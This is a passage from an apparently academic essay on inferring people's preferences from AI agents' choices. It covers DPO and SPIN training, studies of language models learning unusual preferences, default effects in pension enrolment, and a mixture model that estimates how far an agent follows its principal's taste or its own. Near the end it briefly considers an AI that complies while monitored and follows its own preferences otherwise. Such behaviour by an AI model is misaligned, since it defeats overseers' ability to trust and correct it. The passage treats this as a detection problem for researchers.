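reward of an answer = β log(model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hard to compute, but it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Engineers can therefore train the model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues call the log ratio, multiplied by β, the *implicit reward*. Two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt produce the same comparisons and the same best policy. So we can learn from the comparisons which of two answers to a prompt is better and by how much, but not whether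 a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

The default plays a different role here than it did for Ines. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people compare answers by the Bradley-Terry rule, which is the Luce rule for two options and contains no default. Suppose sushi is worth 1.03 more than pizza and 0.69 more than curry, and the reference model suggests pizza, sushi and curry with our usual probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. People comparing sushi with pizza would choose sushi 74 percent of the time. With β = 1, the fully trained model would suggest pizza 50 percent of the time, sushi 40 percent and curry 10 percent. It would suggest pizza more often than sushi only because the reference model did. With β = 0.1, it would suggest sushi about 99.9 percent of the time.

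Comparisons also avoid much of the overlap problem. If a person chooses pizza over sushi, training raises the implicit reward of pizza, even though the model would probably have suggested pizza anyway. The comparison records that the person rejected sushi, which a record of accepted suggestions leaves out.

### Why the training signal fades

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and engineers often have only demonstrations, or example answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method called SPIN that turns demonstrations into comparisons. In each round, the model answers every prompt and is then trained to rank the human answer above its own. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that SPIN is similar to direct preference optimization. The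 main difference is that SPIN assumes the demonstration is better instead of having a person compare the two answers.

We can see what SPIN learns by counting pairs of one demonstration and one model answer. Suppose the demonstrations are 50 percent pizza, 40 percent sushi and 10 percent curry, while the model suggests them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The demonstration is sushi and the model's answer is pizza in 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. The first case is 2.8 times as common as the second, and the log of 2.8 is 1.03. With enough data, the implicit reward SPIN fits is exactly the utility gap we calculated for Ines, with the model's current policy as *p*₀ and *b* = 1.

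If the model learns the demonstrator's proportions and another round begins, sushi beats pizza in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of pairs and loses to it in 20 percent, so its fitted advantage is 0. The demonstrator's tastes haven't changed, but the implicit reward measures distance from the default, which has moved.

The training signal shrinks in the same way. At the start of each round, the average push on the model's score for an option is proportional to the demonstrator's probability of choosing it minus the model's. That difference is −0.2 for pizza, 0.2 for sushi and 0 for curry in the first round, and 0 for all three once the proportions match. At that point, the two answers are identical in 42 percent of pairs, which leaves nothing to rank, and in the rest, opposing pushes cancel on average. Supervised fine-tuning has the same property. This is the right result for imitation, since the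 model has nothing left to copy. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective reaches its optimum only when the model matches the demonstrations.

In the SPIN experiments, the model could still learn from demonstrations it had already been trained on. It had 7 billion parameters and had been through supervised fine-tuning on a collection of conversations. More supervised fine-tuning on the same collection brought no lasting gain, but SPIN, using 50,000 prompts from it, raised the model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

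Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that the vanishing signal makes SPIN unstable, because when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the loss is the same for every policy. That is true of identical pairs, but it overstates the problem when answers vary. If the model's answers and the demonstrations come from the same distribution, the pairs that differ still penalize moving away from that distribution on average, because the loss is convex. The problem is more likely that the average signal becomes small compared with the noise from individual pairs.

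Wang and colleagues also observe that under SPIN, human answers can have higher implicit rewards than the model's answers even though the model is still less likely to produce them. They treat this as a defect of the method. But we should expect this pattern whenever a reward is measured relative to a default. It also appears in the lunch example, where sushi has the higher reward although pizza is more frequent.

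Their remedy is to add a second comparison, between the model's current answers and its answers before training, which doesn't disappear as the current answers approach the demonstrations. In their experiments the method matched supervised fine-tuning with a quarter of the data. But the second comparison adds no information about what the demonstrator wants. It assumes that the model's later answers are better than its earlier ones, which is reasonable only if the demonstrations have moved the model in the right direction, and demonstrations that match the initial model from the start don't move it in any direction.

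These methods miss the evidence in an approved draft. If Ines sends the agent's email unedited, the demonstration and the model's answer are identical, so SPIN gets no training signal from the pair. But if editing the draft would have been easy, the agent could still have inferred from the likelihood ratio that she had no strong objection to it.

### How well language models learn unusual preferences

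A language model that infers preferences also starts with expectations about what people want. These help when the principal is typical, but when the principal is unusual, the model has to drop them if the evidence contradicts them. Early results were poor. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tested whether examples favoring one value would make a model reverse its original choice in an ethical dilemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed 13.6 percent of its choices after one example and 44.1 percent when given more examples.

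The most direct test is in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one a simulated user wanted. There were 624 kinds of user, covering unusual preferences as fully as common ones. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly reached 81 percent accuracy on new sets of flights. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 37 percent after both one round and five, where guessing would give 33. Extending the interaction to thirty rounds didn't help.

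The same model did much better with real people. When 500 participants replaced the simulated users, the untrained models made fairly good recommendations from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most participants wanted ordinary things, such as cheaper flights. Qiu and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by returning to simulated users and keeping only those whose preferences matched ones the participants had stated. Gemma's accuracy rose to about 60 percent. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the underlying default as an assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option. So a test on typical users can make a model seem to have learned their preferences when it has only guessed them.

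The researchers then asked Gemma to predict users' preferences before any interaction, and measured how far each simulated user's preferences were from those predictions. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance, on a scale from 0 to about 2, while the exact Bayesian program's accuracy hardly varied with distance. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured each system's distances from its own prior, and Gemma's stated expectations may not be what drives its recommendations. The result is still good evidence that Gemma is less accurate when users' preferences conflict with its defaults.

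Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 76 percent, and the penalty for unusual users disappeared. Training on the users' actual choices gave only 61 percent. The program's recommendations seem to work better as training data because they reflect only the evidence available at the time. When the program began with a prior opposite to Gemma's, training on its recommendations still produced 66 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on giving Gemma the right prior.

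Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal representations of these models. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the ideal recommendation 84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the version trained on users' choices. The estimates of the user's preferences that they read from its middle layers were also closer to the ideal beliefs than those from the other version. When the researchers inserted a different prior about the user into those layers, the recommendations partly followed it. This suggests that the model combines its prior with the evidence in a representation of the user that engineers could inspect.

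These are small models, and newer ones are much better at learning from demonstrations. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could infer household preferences in a simulator. A model sees three demonstrations and has to name the preference that applies to a new instruction. Some preferences are about where things go, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or the pantry, and others are about the order of tasks. The table shows the models' accuracy when they received written logs of the actions.

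| Model | Placement, no demonstrations | Placement, three demonstrations | Order, no demonstrations | Order, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 92.5% | 18.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 18.0% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 91.3% | 18.6% | 76.5% |

On placement tasks, common sense gives the right answer more than four times in five, so most demonstrations only confirm the model's default. The final score of about 90 percent is therefore poor evidence of learning. The share of the initial error that the demonstrations remove is a better measure. They remove 42 to 58 percent of it on placement tasks and 71 to 73 percent on order tasks, although order is harder overall. This may be because the remaining placement errors are mostly cases where the model has a confident default and the principal departs from it, while on order tasks the model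 has no clear default to begin with. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *CUPID* (2025) asked models to infer preferences from earlier conversations, and none scored above 60 percent on a measure that combines precision and completeness. Models repeatedly gave the commonsense preference for the request and ignored the conversations. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often models drew conclusions about a user that the evidence didn't support. Across twelve models, the rate was 44.8 percent for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0 percent for users who contradicted one, and it was higher for the first group in every model. Models seem more likely to go beyond the evidence when it matches their existing assumptions.

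No published experiment on the newest models appears to vary only whether a preference agrees with the model's default while keeping the demonstrations equally informative. A tester could adapt Qiu and colleagues' flight task by pairing each user who shares the model's expectations with one who has the opposite tastes, then choosing sets of flights from which the exact Bayesian program learns equally fast about both. Any difference in the model's accuracy between the two users would then come from its defaults.

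## Principals who accept the default option

Overlap can also come from the principal's side. A default takes effect unless someone objects, so accepting it takes no effort, and people do so for many reasons besides liking it. We need to know how much acceptance reveals about a principal's preferences and how an agent could learn more.

Let *d* be the default option, and let *c* be what switching costs the principal in time and trouble, in the same units as utility. If the principal considers an alternative *x* and still keeps *d*, then

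*u*(*x*) − *u*(*d*) ≤ *c*

If a principal accepts the default, we can infer only that no alternative they considered is better than it by more than *c*. The default could be far better than the alternatives, or worse than one of them by as much as *c*.

Switching away from the default takes effort, so a departure is stronger evidence of a principal's preferences than an acceptance. A principal who switches from the default *d* to *x* values *x* more than *d* by at least *c*, the effort of switching. Suppose a booking app reserves a seat in a train's ordinary car, and moving to the quiet car takes effort that the traveler would pay 3 dollars to avoid. A traveler who moves values the quiet car at least 3 dollars more than the ordinary car, while one who stays may prefer the ordinary car or prefer the quiet car by up to 3 dollars.

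The bound can mislead when the principal could switch on any day. Suppose switching takes 50 dollars' worth of effort and would then gain someone 5 dollars a day. The gain would cover the effort in ten days, so keeping the default for a year seems to show that the gain is tiny. But suppose this person values everything after today at 90 percent. Switching today costs 50 dollars. Switching tomorrow seems to cost 45, plus 4.50 for the lost day's gain, for a total of 49.50. They decide to switch tomorrow, and tomorrow they make the same calculation. A year of keeping the default then shows only that, each day, waiting until the next day seemed slightly better than switching at once.

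### Edits to a draft

When an agent drafts an email, the default is to send it unchanged. Suppose opening the editor takes Ines 5 units of effort and each change takes 1 more. If she approves a draft without opening it, a better greeting could still have been worth up to 6 units of effort to her. The draft could also have five flaws, each worth 1.9 units to fix. Fixing them all would gain her 9.5 units but take 10, so she sends it.

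If a principal opens the draft to correct a date and reads the greeting but leaves it alone, a better greeting is worth at most 1 to her. An unchanged greeting is therefore much better evidence of her preferences in a draft she edited than in one she approved without edits. An agent that gives every unedited sentence equal weight ignores this difference.

Edits also reveal some preferences more readily than others. Replacing a word is quick, while reorganizing an argument may take longer than writing a new email. A record of Ines's edits will therefore contain many small corrections and few large ones, even if she cares more about the argument. An agent that learned only from these edits could match her punctuation very well but keep using a structure she dislikes.

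### How strongly defaults affect choices

The best-known evidence comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), a study of retirement saving at a large American health care and insurance company. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up for the company's savings plan. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It set their contribution at 3 percent of pay and put the money in a low-risk money market fund. Employees could change either setting at any time.

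Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one. Employees weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, but the groups were similar in most respects. The company had also shortened the waiting period for joining the plan, but a separate comparison suggested that this made almost no difference.

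Among employees hired under automatic enrollment, 61 percent had the default arrangement, a 3 percent contribution held entirely in the money market fund. Only about 1 percent of earlier hires had chosen that combination. An observer who treated acceptance as preference would conclude that most of the later hires preferred an arrangement that almost nobody had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

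The default also changed the choices of people who would have saved anyway. If every employee whom automatic enrollment brought into the plan had stayed at 3 percent, about 53 percent of new hires would have been contributing at that rate, but 65 percent were. Madrian and Shea infer that the other 12 percent of new hires would have joined without automatic enrollment but chosen a different rate.

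These effects can last. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had both the default rate and the default fund after three years.

Pension plans are an unusually favorable setting for defaults, because the decision is complicated and easy to postpone. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If half of people would choose an option when it isn't the default, an effect of this size on a normal scale would raise that share to about 75 percent when it is.

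The studies' results vary widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that 98 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling error, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. An agent therefore can't apply a standard correction from this literature to its own principals and has to measure the effect of its own defaults.

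### Assigning the default at random

Goldin and Reck's method uses such a measurement to recover preferences. Suppose the booking app randomly preselects either the quiet car or the ordinary car for each traveler. 80 percent of travelers choose the quiet car when it is preselected, and 50 percent choose it when the ordinary car is preselected.

Each traveler faces only one default, so we never see what the same person would have done under the other. But if defaults only ever attract people, there can be just three kinds of traveler:

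| Kind of traveler | Share | Quiet car preselected | Ordinary car preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses quiet | 50% | Quiet | Quiet |
| Always chooses ordinary | 20% | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Keeps the default | 30% | Quiet | Ordinary |

The 50 percent who moved to the quiet car would have kept it if the app had preselected it, and the 20 percent who left the quiet car would have stayed in the ordinary one. The coin made the two groups alike, so both shares apply to all travelers. Goldin and Reck call the travelers in the first two rows *consistent*. They make up 70 percent of travelers, and 50/70 of them, or about 71 percent, prefer the quiet car.

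We can't tell from the choices what the other 30 percent prefer. The share of all travelers who prefer the quiet car is therefore between 50 percent (if the 30 percent all prefer the ordinary car) and 80 percent (if they all prefer the quiet one), the two figures we started with.

An agent can also use these shares to judge what one traveler prefers. A traveler who moves to the quiet car prefers it. Of every 80 who keep a preselected quiet car, at least 50 (62.5 percent) prefer it. But of every 50 who keep a preselected ordinary car, only 20 are sure to prefer it. The other 30 would keep whichever car was preselected, so up to 60 percent of those who keep the ordinary car might prefer the quiet one.

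If the agent books many trips for the same person, it can flip the coin each time and see whether that person is consistent. This takes longer, and Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people meet different defaults can affect their choices.

### The assumptions and how to check them

The calculation relies on four assumptions.

One assumption is frame separability, which means that the default doesn't change what people prefer. It fails if people read the default as advice. For example, a traveler who thinks the app preselected the ordinary car because the quiet car is dirty today has a reason to want the ordinary one. Madrian and Shea believe that many employees treated the company's default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this explains much of the effect, because employees who were already at the company would have moved their contributions toward the new default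 rate if they had taken it as advice, and they didn't.

This objection is harder to dismiss for an AI agent, whose suggestions are often meant as advice. The agent could tell people that it picked the default by flipping a coin. If the effect shrank, at least part of it was probably due to people taking the default as advice.

Another assumption is that the people who face each default are otherwise alike. Random assignment makes them alike apart from chance differences. In the pension study, the default depended on hiring dates, so researchers can only check whether the groups are alike in their recorded characteristics. An agent violates this assumption if it preselects whatever it expects each principal to like, because the people who see the quiet car preselected are then those who seemed likely to want it.

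The method also assumes that people who choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option. They might instead make the same mistake twice. If the app describes the quiet car misleadingly, some travelers will avoid it under either default, and the method will count them as preferring the ordinary car. Randomizing the default can't reveal this mistake, so the experimenter would have to vary the description too.

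The last assumption, frame monotonicity, is that nobody chooses an option only when it *isn't* the default. We can't confirm this without seeing the same people under both defaults, but we can sometimes refute it. If any group of travelers chose the quiet car less often when the app preselected it, and sampling error couldn't explain the difference, some of them must violate the assumption. In the pension data, enrollment was higher under automatic enrollment in every group that Goldin and Reck examined. The meta-analysis includes negative default effects, so this pattern won't hold everywhere.

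Dropping the assumption makes the conclusions much weaker. Let *f* be the percentage of travelers who always reject the default. Then 50 − *f* percent consistently choose the quiet car and 20 − *f* percent consistently choose the ordinary car, so *f* can be at most 20. Among consistent travelers, the share who prefer the quiet car now lies between 71 and 100 percent. Among all travelers, it lies between 30 and 100 percent, so fewer than a third may prefer the quiet car even though at least half chose it under each default.

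### What the people who follow defaults want

Goldin and Reck apply the method to data from the same company. In their sample, 49.1 percent of employees enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9 percent when enrollment was automatic. So 63.2 percent were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. With Madrian and Shea's figures of 37 and 86 percent, the same formula gives about 73 percent, but only half of employees are consistent.

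An agent most needs to know about the employees who followed the default, and their choices reveal least. Goldin and Reck compare several assumptions about them:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| No further assumption | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
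| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, people follow the default when little is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The assumption in the second row looks doubtful, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who preferred to enroll. The choice between the last two rows depends on why people keep defaults. If they do so mainly because of habit or education, matching people by their characteristics is reasonable. If they keep the default when they have little to gain from switching, as in the bound at the start of this section, people who keep it differ from those who leave it even when their recorded characteristics are the same. All three single estimates still give a majority for enrollment, but their figures for the followers differ by more than 20 percentage points.

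An experimenter can learn about some of the followers directly by making the default easier to leave. Suppose the booking app replaces a long form with a single button, and 75 percent of travelers then choose the quiet car when the app preselects it, while 60 percent do when it doesn't. The share of travelers who choose consistently has risen from 70 to 85 percent, and the share who consistently choose the quiet car has risen from 50 to 60 percent. So two-thirds of the travelers who became consistent (10 of 15 percentage points) prefer the quiet car. The share of all travelers who prefer it now lies between 60 and 75 percent.

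Goldin and Reck call a change of this kind a *decision quality instrument*. It must affect how easily people follow the default without changing which option they prefer or making anyone who was consistent start following the default. Time pressure or a distracting memory task could serve the same purpose by making people more, rather than less, likely to accept the default.

### When the principal overlooks options

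We have assumed so far that a principal who departs from the default has considered everything on offer. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a principal who overlooks some options at random. Each option has a fixed probability of being noticed, regardless of which other options the principal notices. The principal picks the best option they notice, and the default takes effect only if they notice none. If *g*(*a*) is the probability of noticing option *a*, then

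probability of choosing *a* = *g*(*a*) × (the product of 1 − *g*(*b*) over every option *b* better than *a*)

Suppose Ines has a standing order for sandwiches that goes through on Fridays when she notices nothing else. She prefers sushi to pizza, but she notices sushi 40 percent of the time and pizza 80 percent of the time. When both are available, she orders sushi 40 percent of the time. She orders pizza when she notices it and misses the sushi, which happens 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, of the time. She gets the sandwiches on the remaining 12 percent of Fridays. Pizza is her most frequent order even though she always picks sushi when she notices both.

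The agent can find out whether she prefers pizza or sushi by taking each off the menu in turn. Without sushi, her pizza orders rise from 48 to 80 percent. Without pizza, her sushi orders stay at 40 percent. In this model, removing *b* makes *a* more likely only if the principal prefers *b* to *a*, because a worse option never stops anyone from choosing a better one they have noticed. She therefore prefers sushi. Under the Luce rule, removing pizza would instead raise sushi orders to 0.4/0.52, or 77 percent, so the same experiment also tests which model fits.

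The default orders reveal how much attention each option gets. Suppose Ines notices curry half the time. The sandwiches then arrive 12 percent of the time when the menu is pizza and sushi, 30 percent when it is sushi and curry, and 10 percent when it is pizza and curry. Manzini and Mariotti's formula gives

*g*(sushi) = 1 − √(0.12 × 0.30 / 0.10) = 0.4

The agent can calculate this without knowing what she prefers or how often she orders sushi. The formula works because multiplying the default probabilities for the two menus with sushi, then dividing by the default probability for the menu without it, leaves only the square of the probability that she overlooks sushi. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice probabilities from every possible menu uniquely determine both the preference ranking and the attention probabilities.

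That result depends on attention staying the same when the menu changes. If the probability of noticing an option can vary freely between menus, any preference ranking is consistent with any set of choice probabilities, as long as each option has some chance of being chosen. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands in which noticing one brand was nearly independent of noticing another, which supports their assumption in that setting. The assumption is less plausible for an app that moves sushi to the top of the screen when pizza sells out.

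The default is also essential. Suppose Ines kept looking whenever she noticed nothing, until she noticed something. With only two options, the same choice frequencies would then fit a preference for either one. The agent can separate attention from preference because Ines ends up with sandwiches on some Fridays.

Manzini and Mariotti note that, even with perfect data, the choices their model attributes to overlooked options could also come from someone who notices everything but is only sometimes in the mood for each option, and otherwise prefers the default. The difference matters for giving advice. Ines would be glad to get the sushi by mistake if she had overlooked it, but annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it. To find out whether to point out the sushi, an agent would have to ask her, or point it out and see what she does.

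### When consistency tests can detect acceptance

Whether consistency tests such as GARP can identify principals who accept whatever they get depends on how the default changes. Suppose a grocery app preselects a basket each month and the principal always accepts it. If the basket is always two kilos of rice and two of beans, the principal passes, like the repeat buyer described earlier. If the app preselects the baskets that Ruth bought, the principal fails, as Ruth did. If it preselects Omar's baskets, the principal passes.

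In general, a principal who always accepts the default passes a test of rationality exactly when the list of defaults would pass it. If an agent chooses defaults by maximizing a utility function, every principal who always accepts will look rational, and the utility function the agent infers from their choices could be its own. The agent can detect this acceptance only if the defaults change in ways that no single preference could explain, as random changes eventually will.

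### Charging people to leave the default

*The Priced Survey Methodology* (Seror, 2023) combines changing defaults with prices. Respondents answer the same survey several times, freely in the first round. In each later round they start from a default answer and spend tokens to move away from it, at a price per point that differs between questions and rounds.

Suppose someone rates their agreement with two statements on scales from 0 to 10 and answers 6 and 7 in the first round. In a later round, the default is (0, 0), and each point costs 1 token on the first question and 2 on the second. Returning to (6, 7) would cost 20 tokens, but the respondent has only 18. In another round, the default is (10, 10) and the prices are reversed, so returning would cost 11 tokens, but the respondent has only 9. The defaults come from all four corners of the answer space in random order, and the budget is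 always slightly too small to return to the original answer.

Afriat's theorem doesn't apply directly because people have an ideal answer and dislike moving past it, so more agreement isn't always better. Seror therefore measures each answer by its distance from that round's default, as if the respondent were buying distance with tokens. The tokens can't buy enough distance to reach the ideal, so moving toward it is always an improvement. Seror argues that the answers fit a continuous, concave utility function with a single peak if and only if these distances satisfy GARP.

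Seror tried the method on 100 online participants, with nine rounds and two statements about self-interest and helping others. The average efficiency index was 92 percent, and about 60 percent of participants never violated GARP. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because simulated participants who answered at random violated GARP only 54 percent of the time.

The test also fails to detect people who keep every default. They spend no tokens, so none of their answers is revealed preferred to a different one. This means they can't violate GARP, so they score 100 percent. An analyst would have to look for unspent tokens to find them.

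*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) largely removes this problem by changing the design. In the July 2026 version, 469 French respondents rated two statements about policy priorities, first freely and then in 19 constrained rounds. In the constrained rounds, linked sliders made respondents spend the whole budget, and each round started at an answer drawn at random from those allowed. Someone who kept every starting answer would therefore be answering at random, and none of the simulated random respondents was fully consistent.

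The new theorem's conclusion is also more limited. Without further restrictions, total indifference fits any set of answers, as it did for shoppers before we assumed that more is better. Seror adds the requirement that utility at each chosen answer rise toward the ideal one. Anyone with a single-peaked utility function meets this requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that someone has one.

Instead of the efficiency index, which needs a common starting point for shrinking every budget, Seror uses the largest share of rounds that fit one ideal answer. The average was 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds. In the simulations, random answers never reached a perfect score, but neither did the average respondent, so the comparison is limited. Comparing 0.82 with the average score of random answers would be more informative. For the median respondent, the ideal answers that fit the most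 rounds covered less than 1 percent of the answer space.

Respondents moved an average of 2.57 points from the starting answer, which Seror takes as evidence that they weren't simply accepting it. A minority could still have accepted most of their starting answers, or some people could have moved but stopped too soon. Because the starting answers were random, an analyst could check for both by testing whether each person's final answer in a round tended to be closer to its starting answer than their choices in similar rounds would predict.

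## Telling the principal's preferences from the AI's own

When a principal accepts every suggestion, the record can reflect the agent's tastes instead of the principal's. The same can happen when Ines tells the agent to take over ordering the Friday lunches. The agent may pick what she would like, or what it would have picked for anyone. How well can she tell from its orders which it is doing?

### Two tastes in one record

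Suleymanov assumes that each order has one of two sources. With probability α the agent chooses by the principal's utility *u*, and otherwise it chooses by its own utility *v*. Both follow the Luce rule, and *u* and *v* are the positive weights in that rule. If *u*(*S*) and *v*(*S*) are the total weights of everything on menu *S*, then

probability that the agent orders *a* from *S* = α × *u*(*a*)/*u*(*S*) + (1 − α) × *v*(*a*)/*v*(*S*)

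The number α is the agent's *compliance*, the extent to which it defers to the principal. *Alignment* is the similarity between *u* and *v*. An agent that prefers curry but always orders according to Ines's taste is fully compliant but badly aligned. If an agent ignores her but happens to share her taste, it is fully aligned and not compliant at all.

In Suleymanov's first example, with meals in place of letters, Ines's weights for sushi, pizza and curry are 3, 2 and 1. The agent's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2.

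| Menu | Ines's choices | Agent's own taste | Agent's actual orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, pizza, curry | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Sushi, pizza | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| Sushi, curry | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Pizza, curry | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 3/5 | 8/15, 7/15 |

An analyst can observe Ines's choices and the agent's orders, but not the column between them. Someone who looked only at the agent's orders from the full menu would conclude that the agent doesn't care what it orders, even though both tastes behind those orders favor some items over others.

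The shorter menus show that something else affects the agent's orders. The agent orders sushi and pizza equally often when curry is available, but orders 7 sushi for every 8 pizzas when it isn't. This violates IIA, the rule that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. Most of the curry orders came from the agent's own taste, and by that taste it prefers pizza to sushi, so without curry more of those orders go to pizza than to sushi.

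### Working out compliance

Suleymanov turns this violation into an estimate of α. Let *S* be the full menu, *T* the menu of sushi and pizza, *a* the agent's probabilities and *h* Ines's. The agent's *own instability* measures how far it violates IIA:

*a*(sushi, *S*) × *a*(pizza, *T*) − *a*(pizza, *S*) × *a*(sushi, *T*) = 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

The *composite instability* measures how badly the agent's odds on one menu predict Ines's odds on the other, and the reverse:

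*a*(sushi, *S*) × *h*(pizza, *T*) + *h*(sushi, *S*) × *a*(pizza, *T*) − *a*(pizza, *S*) × *h*(sushi, *T*) − *h*(pizza, *S*) × *a*(sushi, *T*) = 2/45

Compliance is the first number divided by the second, and 1/45 divided by 2/45 is 1/2.

To see why, let *C* be the composite instability between Ines's choices and the agent's own taste, which nobody observes directly. A single Luce rule has no instability of its own, so if we write the agent's orders as a mixture and multiply out, the agent's own instability reduces to α(1 − α)*C* and its composite instability with Ines reduces to (1 − α)*C*. Dividing the first by the second gives α.

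Once α is known, we can find the agent's own taste by subtraction. Half of the agent's orders from the full menu follow Ines's taste, and she chooses sushi with probability 1/2, so her taste accounts for sushi in 1/4 of all those orders. The agent ordered sushi 1/3 of the time, so the remaining 1/12 came from its own taste. The agent followed its own taste half the time, so its own probability of choosing sushi is 1/6, as in the table.

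The model can also be tested, because every pair of menus that shows a violation must give the same α, and α must lie between 0 and 1. Comparing the full menu with the menu of pizza and curry gives −1/45 divided by −2/45, which is again 1/2. Comparing it with the menu of sushi and curry gives 0 divided by 0, because the two tastes are mirror images and their effects on that pair cancel. If the agent's orders differ from Ines's choices but never violate IIA, the model implies that α is 0.

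### When the agent chooses exactly as the principal would

If the agent's orders have the same probabilities as Ines's choices on every menu, both instabilities are 0 everywhere and the formula gives no answer. The agent may be fully compliant, so that its own taste never affects its orders and *v* could be anything, or it may share her taste, so that α could be anything. Suleymanov proves that this is the only case in which the model's parameters can't be recovered from the two sets of choice probabilities.

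This case is also the most important one for a principal who wants to trust an agent. Suppose two agents order exactly as Ines would. One shares her taste, and the other has the curry-loving taste in the table but complies every time. No one could tell them apart from their past orders. If compliance fell to 1/2 after a software update, the first agent's orders wouldn't change, but the second would order curry from the full menu 1/3 of the time instead of 1/6.

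Suleymanov raises a related worry, that a sophisticated AI might comply while people are monitoring it and follow its own preferences otherwise, and suggests comparing its compliance in the two settings. This could work even if the AI complied perfectly in the laboratory. Its orders there would reveal nothing about *v*, but later failures to comply outside the laboratory could reveal both *v* and the fall in α.

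### How many orders it takes

So far we have assumed the probabilities are known. With a finite number of orders, we can only estimate the agent's own instability, and 1/45 is small enough to be hard to detect.

Suppose a tester collects *n* orders from the full menu and *n* from the menu of sushi and pizza. The *delta method* approximates the variance of an estimate from the variances and covariances of its inputs and the slopes of the formula that combines them. Here the full menu contributes 338/2025 and the short menu 224/2025, so the variance of the estimate is about 562/2025 divided by *n*. For 1/45 to equal two standard errors, *n* has to be 4 × 562, or 2,248 orders from each menu, which would take about 86 years in total at one order every Friday.

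Even then, the estimate would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time, and detecting the violation with 80 percent probability would take nearly twice as many orders. If we knew Ines's probabilities exactly, 2,248 orders from each of these two menus would still leave a wide 95 percent interval for α, from about 0.27 to 0.73.

Finding out why the agent isn't choosing as Ines would takes thousands more orders than finding out that it isn't. She would pick sushi from the full menu half the time, and the agent picks it a third of the time. That gap reaches two standard errors after 32 orders.

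The task gets harder as the agent's taste approaches the principal's. In this example, *C* is the product of two gaps between Ines's taste and the agent's. The first is 3/5 − 1/3, for how often each would pick sushi over pizza on the shorter menu, and the second is 1/2 − 1/6, for how often each would pick curry from the full menu. Both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to the difference between *v* and *u*, so *C* shrinks roughly with the square of that difference. The number of orders needed grows with the inverse square of the violation, and so with the inverse fourth power of the difference in tastes.

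| Agent's own weights (sushi, pizza, curry) | IIA violation | Orders needed per menu |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/45 | 2,248 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1/240 | about 75,000 |
| 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 1/1,080 | about 1.6 million |

Each row halves the distance to Ines's weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the halving continued, each step would eventually multiply the number of orders needed by 16. The increases here are even larger because the tastes start so far apart.

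High compliance causes the same difficulty, because the violation is proportional to α(1 − α). With the original weights, if an agent follows its own taste once in a hundred orders, a tester would need about 1.9 million orders per menu. A tester can give a language model the same menu thousands of times in an afternoon, or sometimes read its probabilities directly, but can't collect thousands of choices from Ines.

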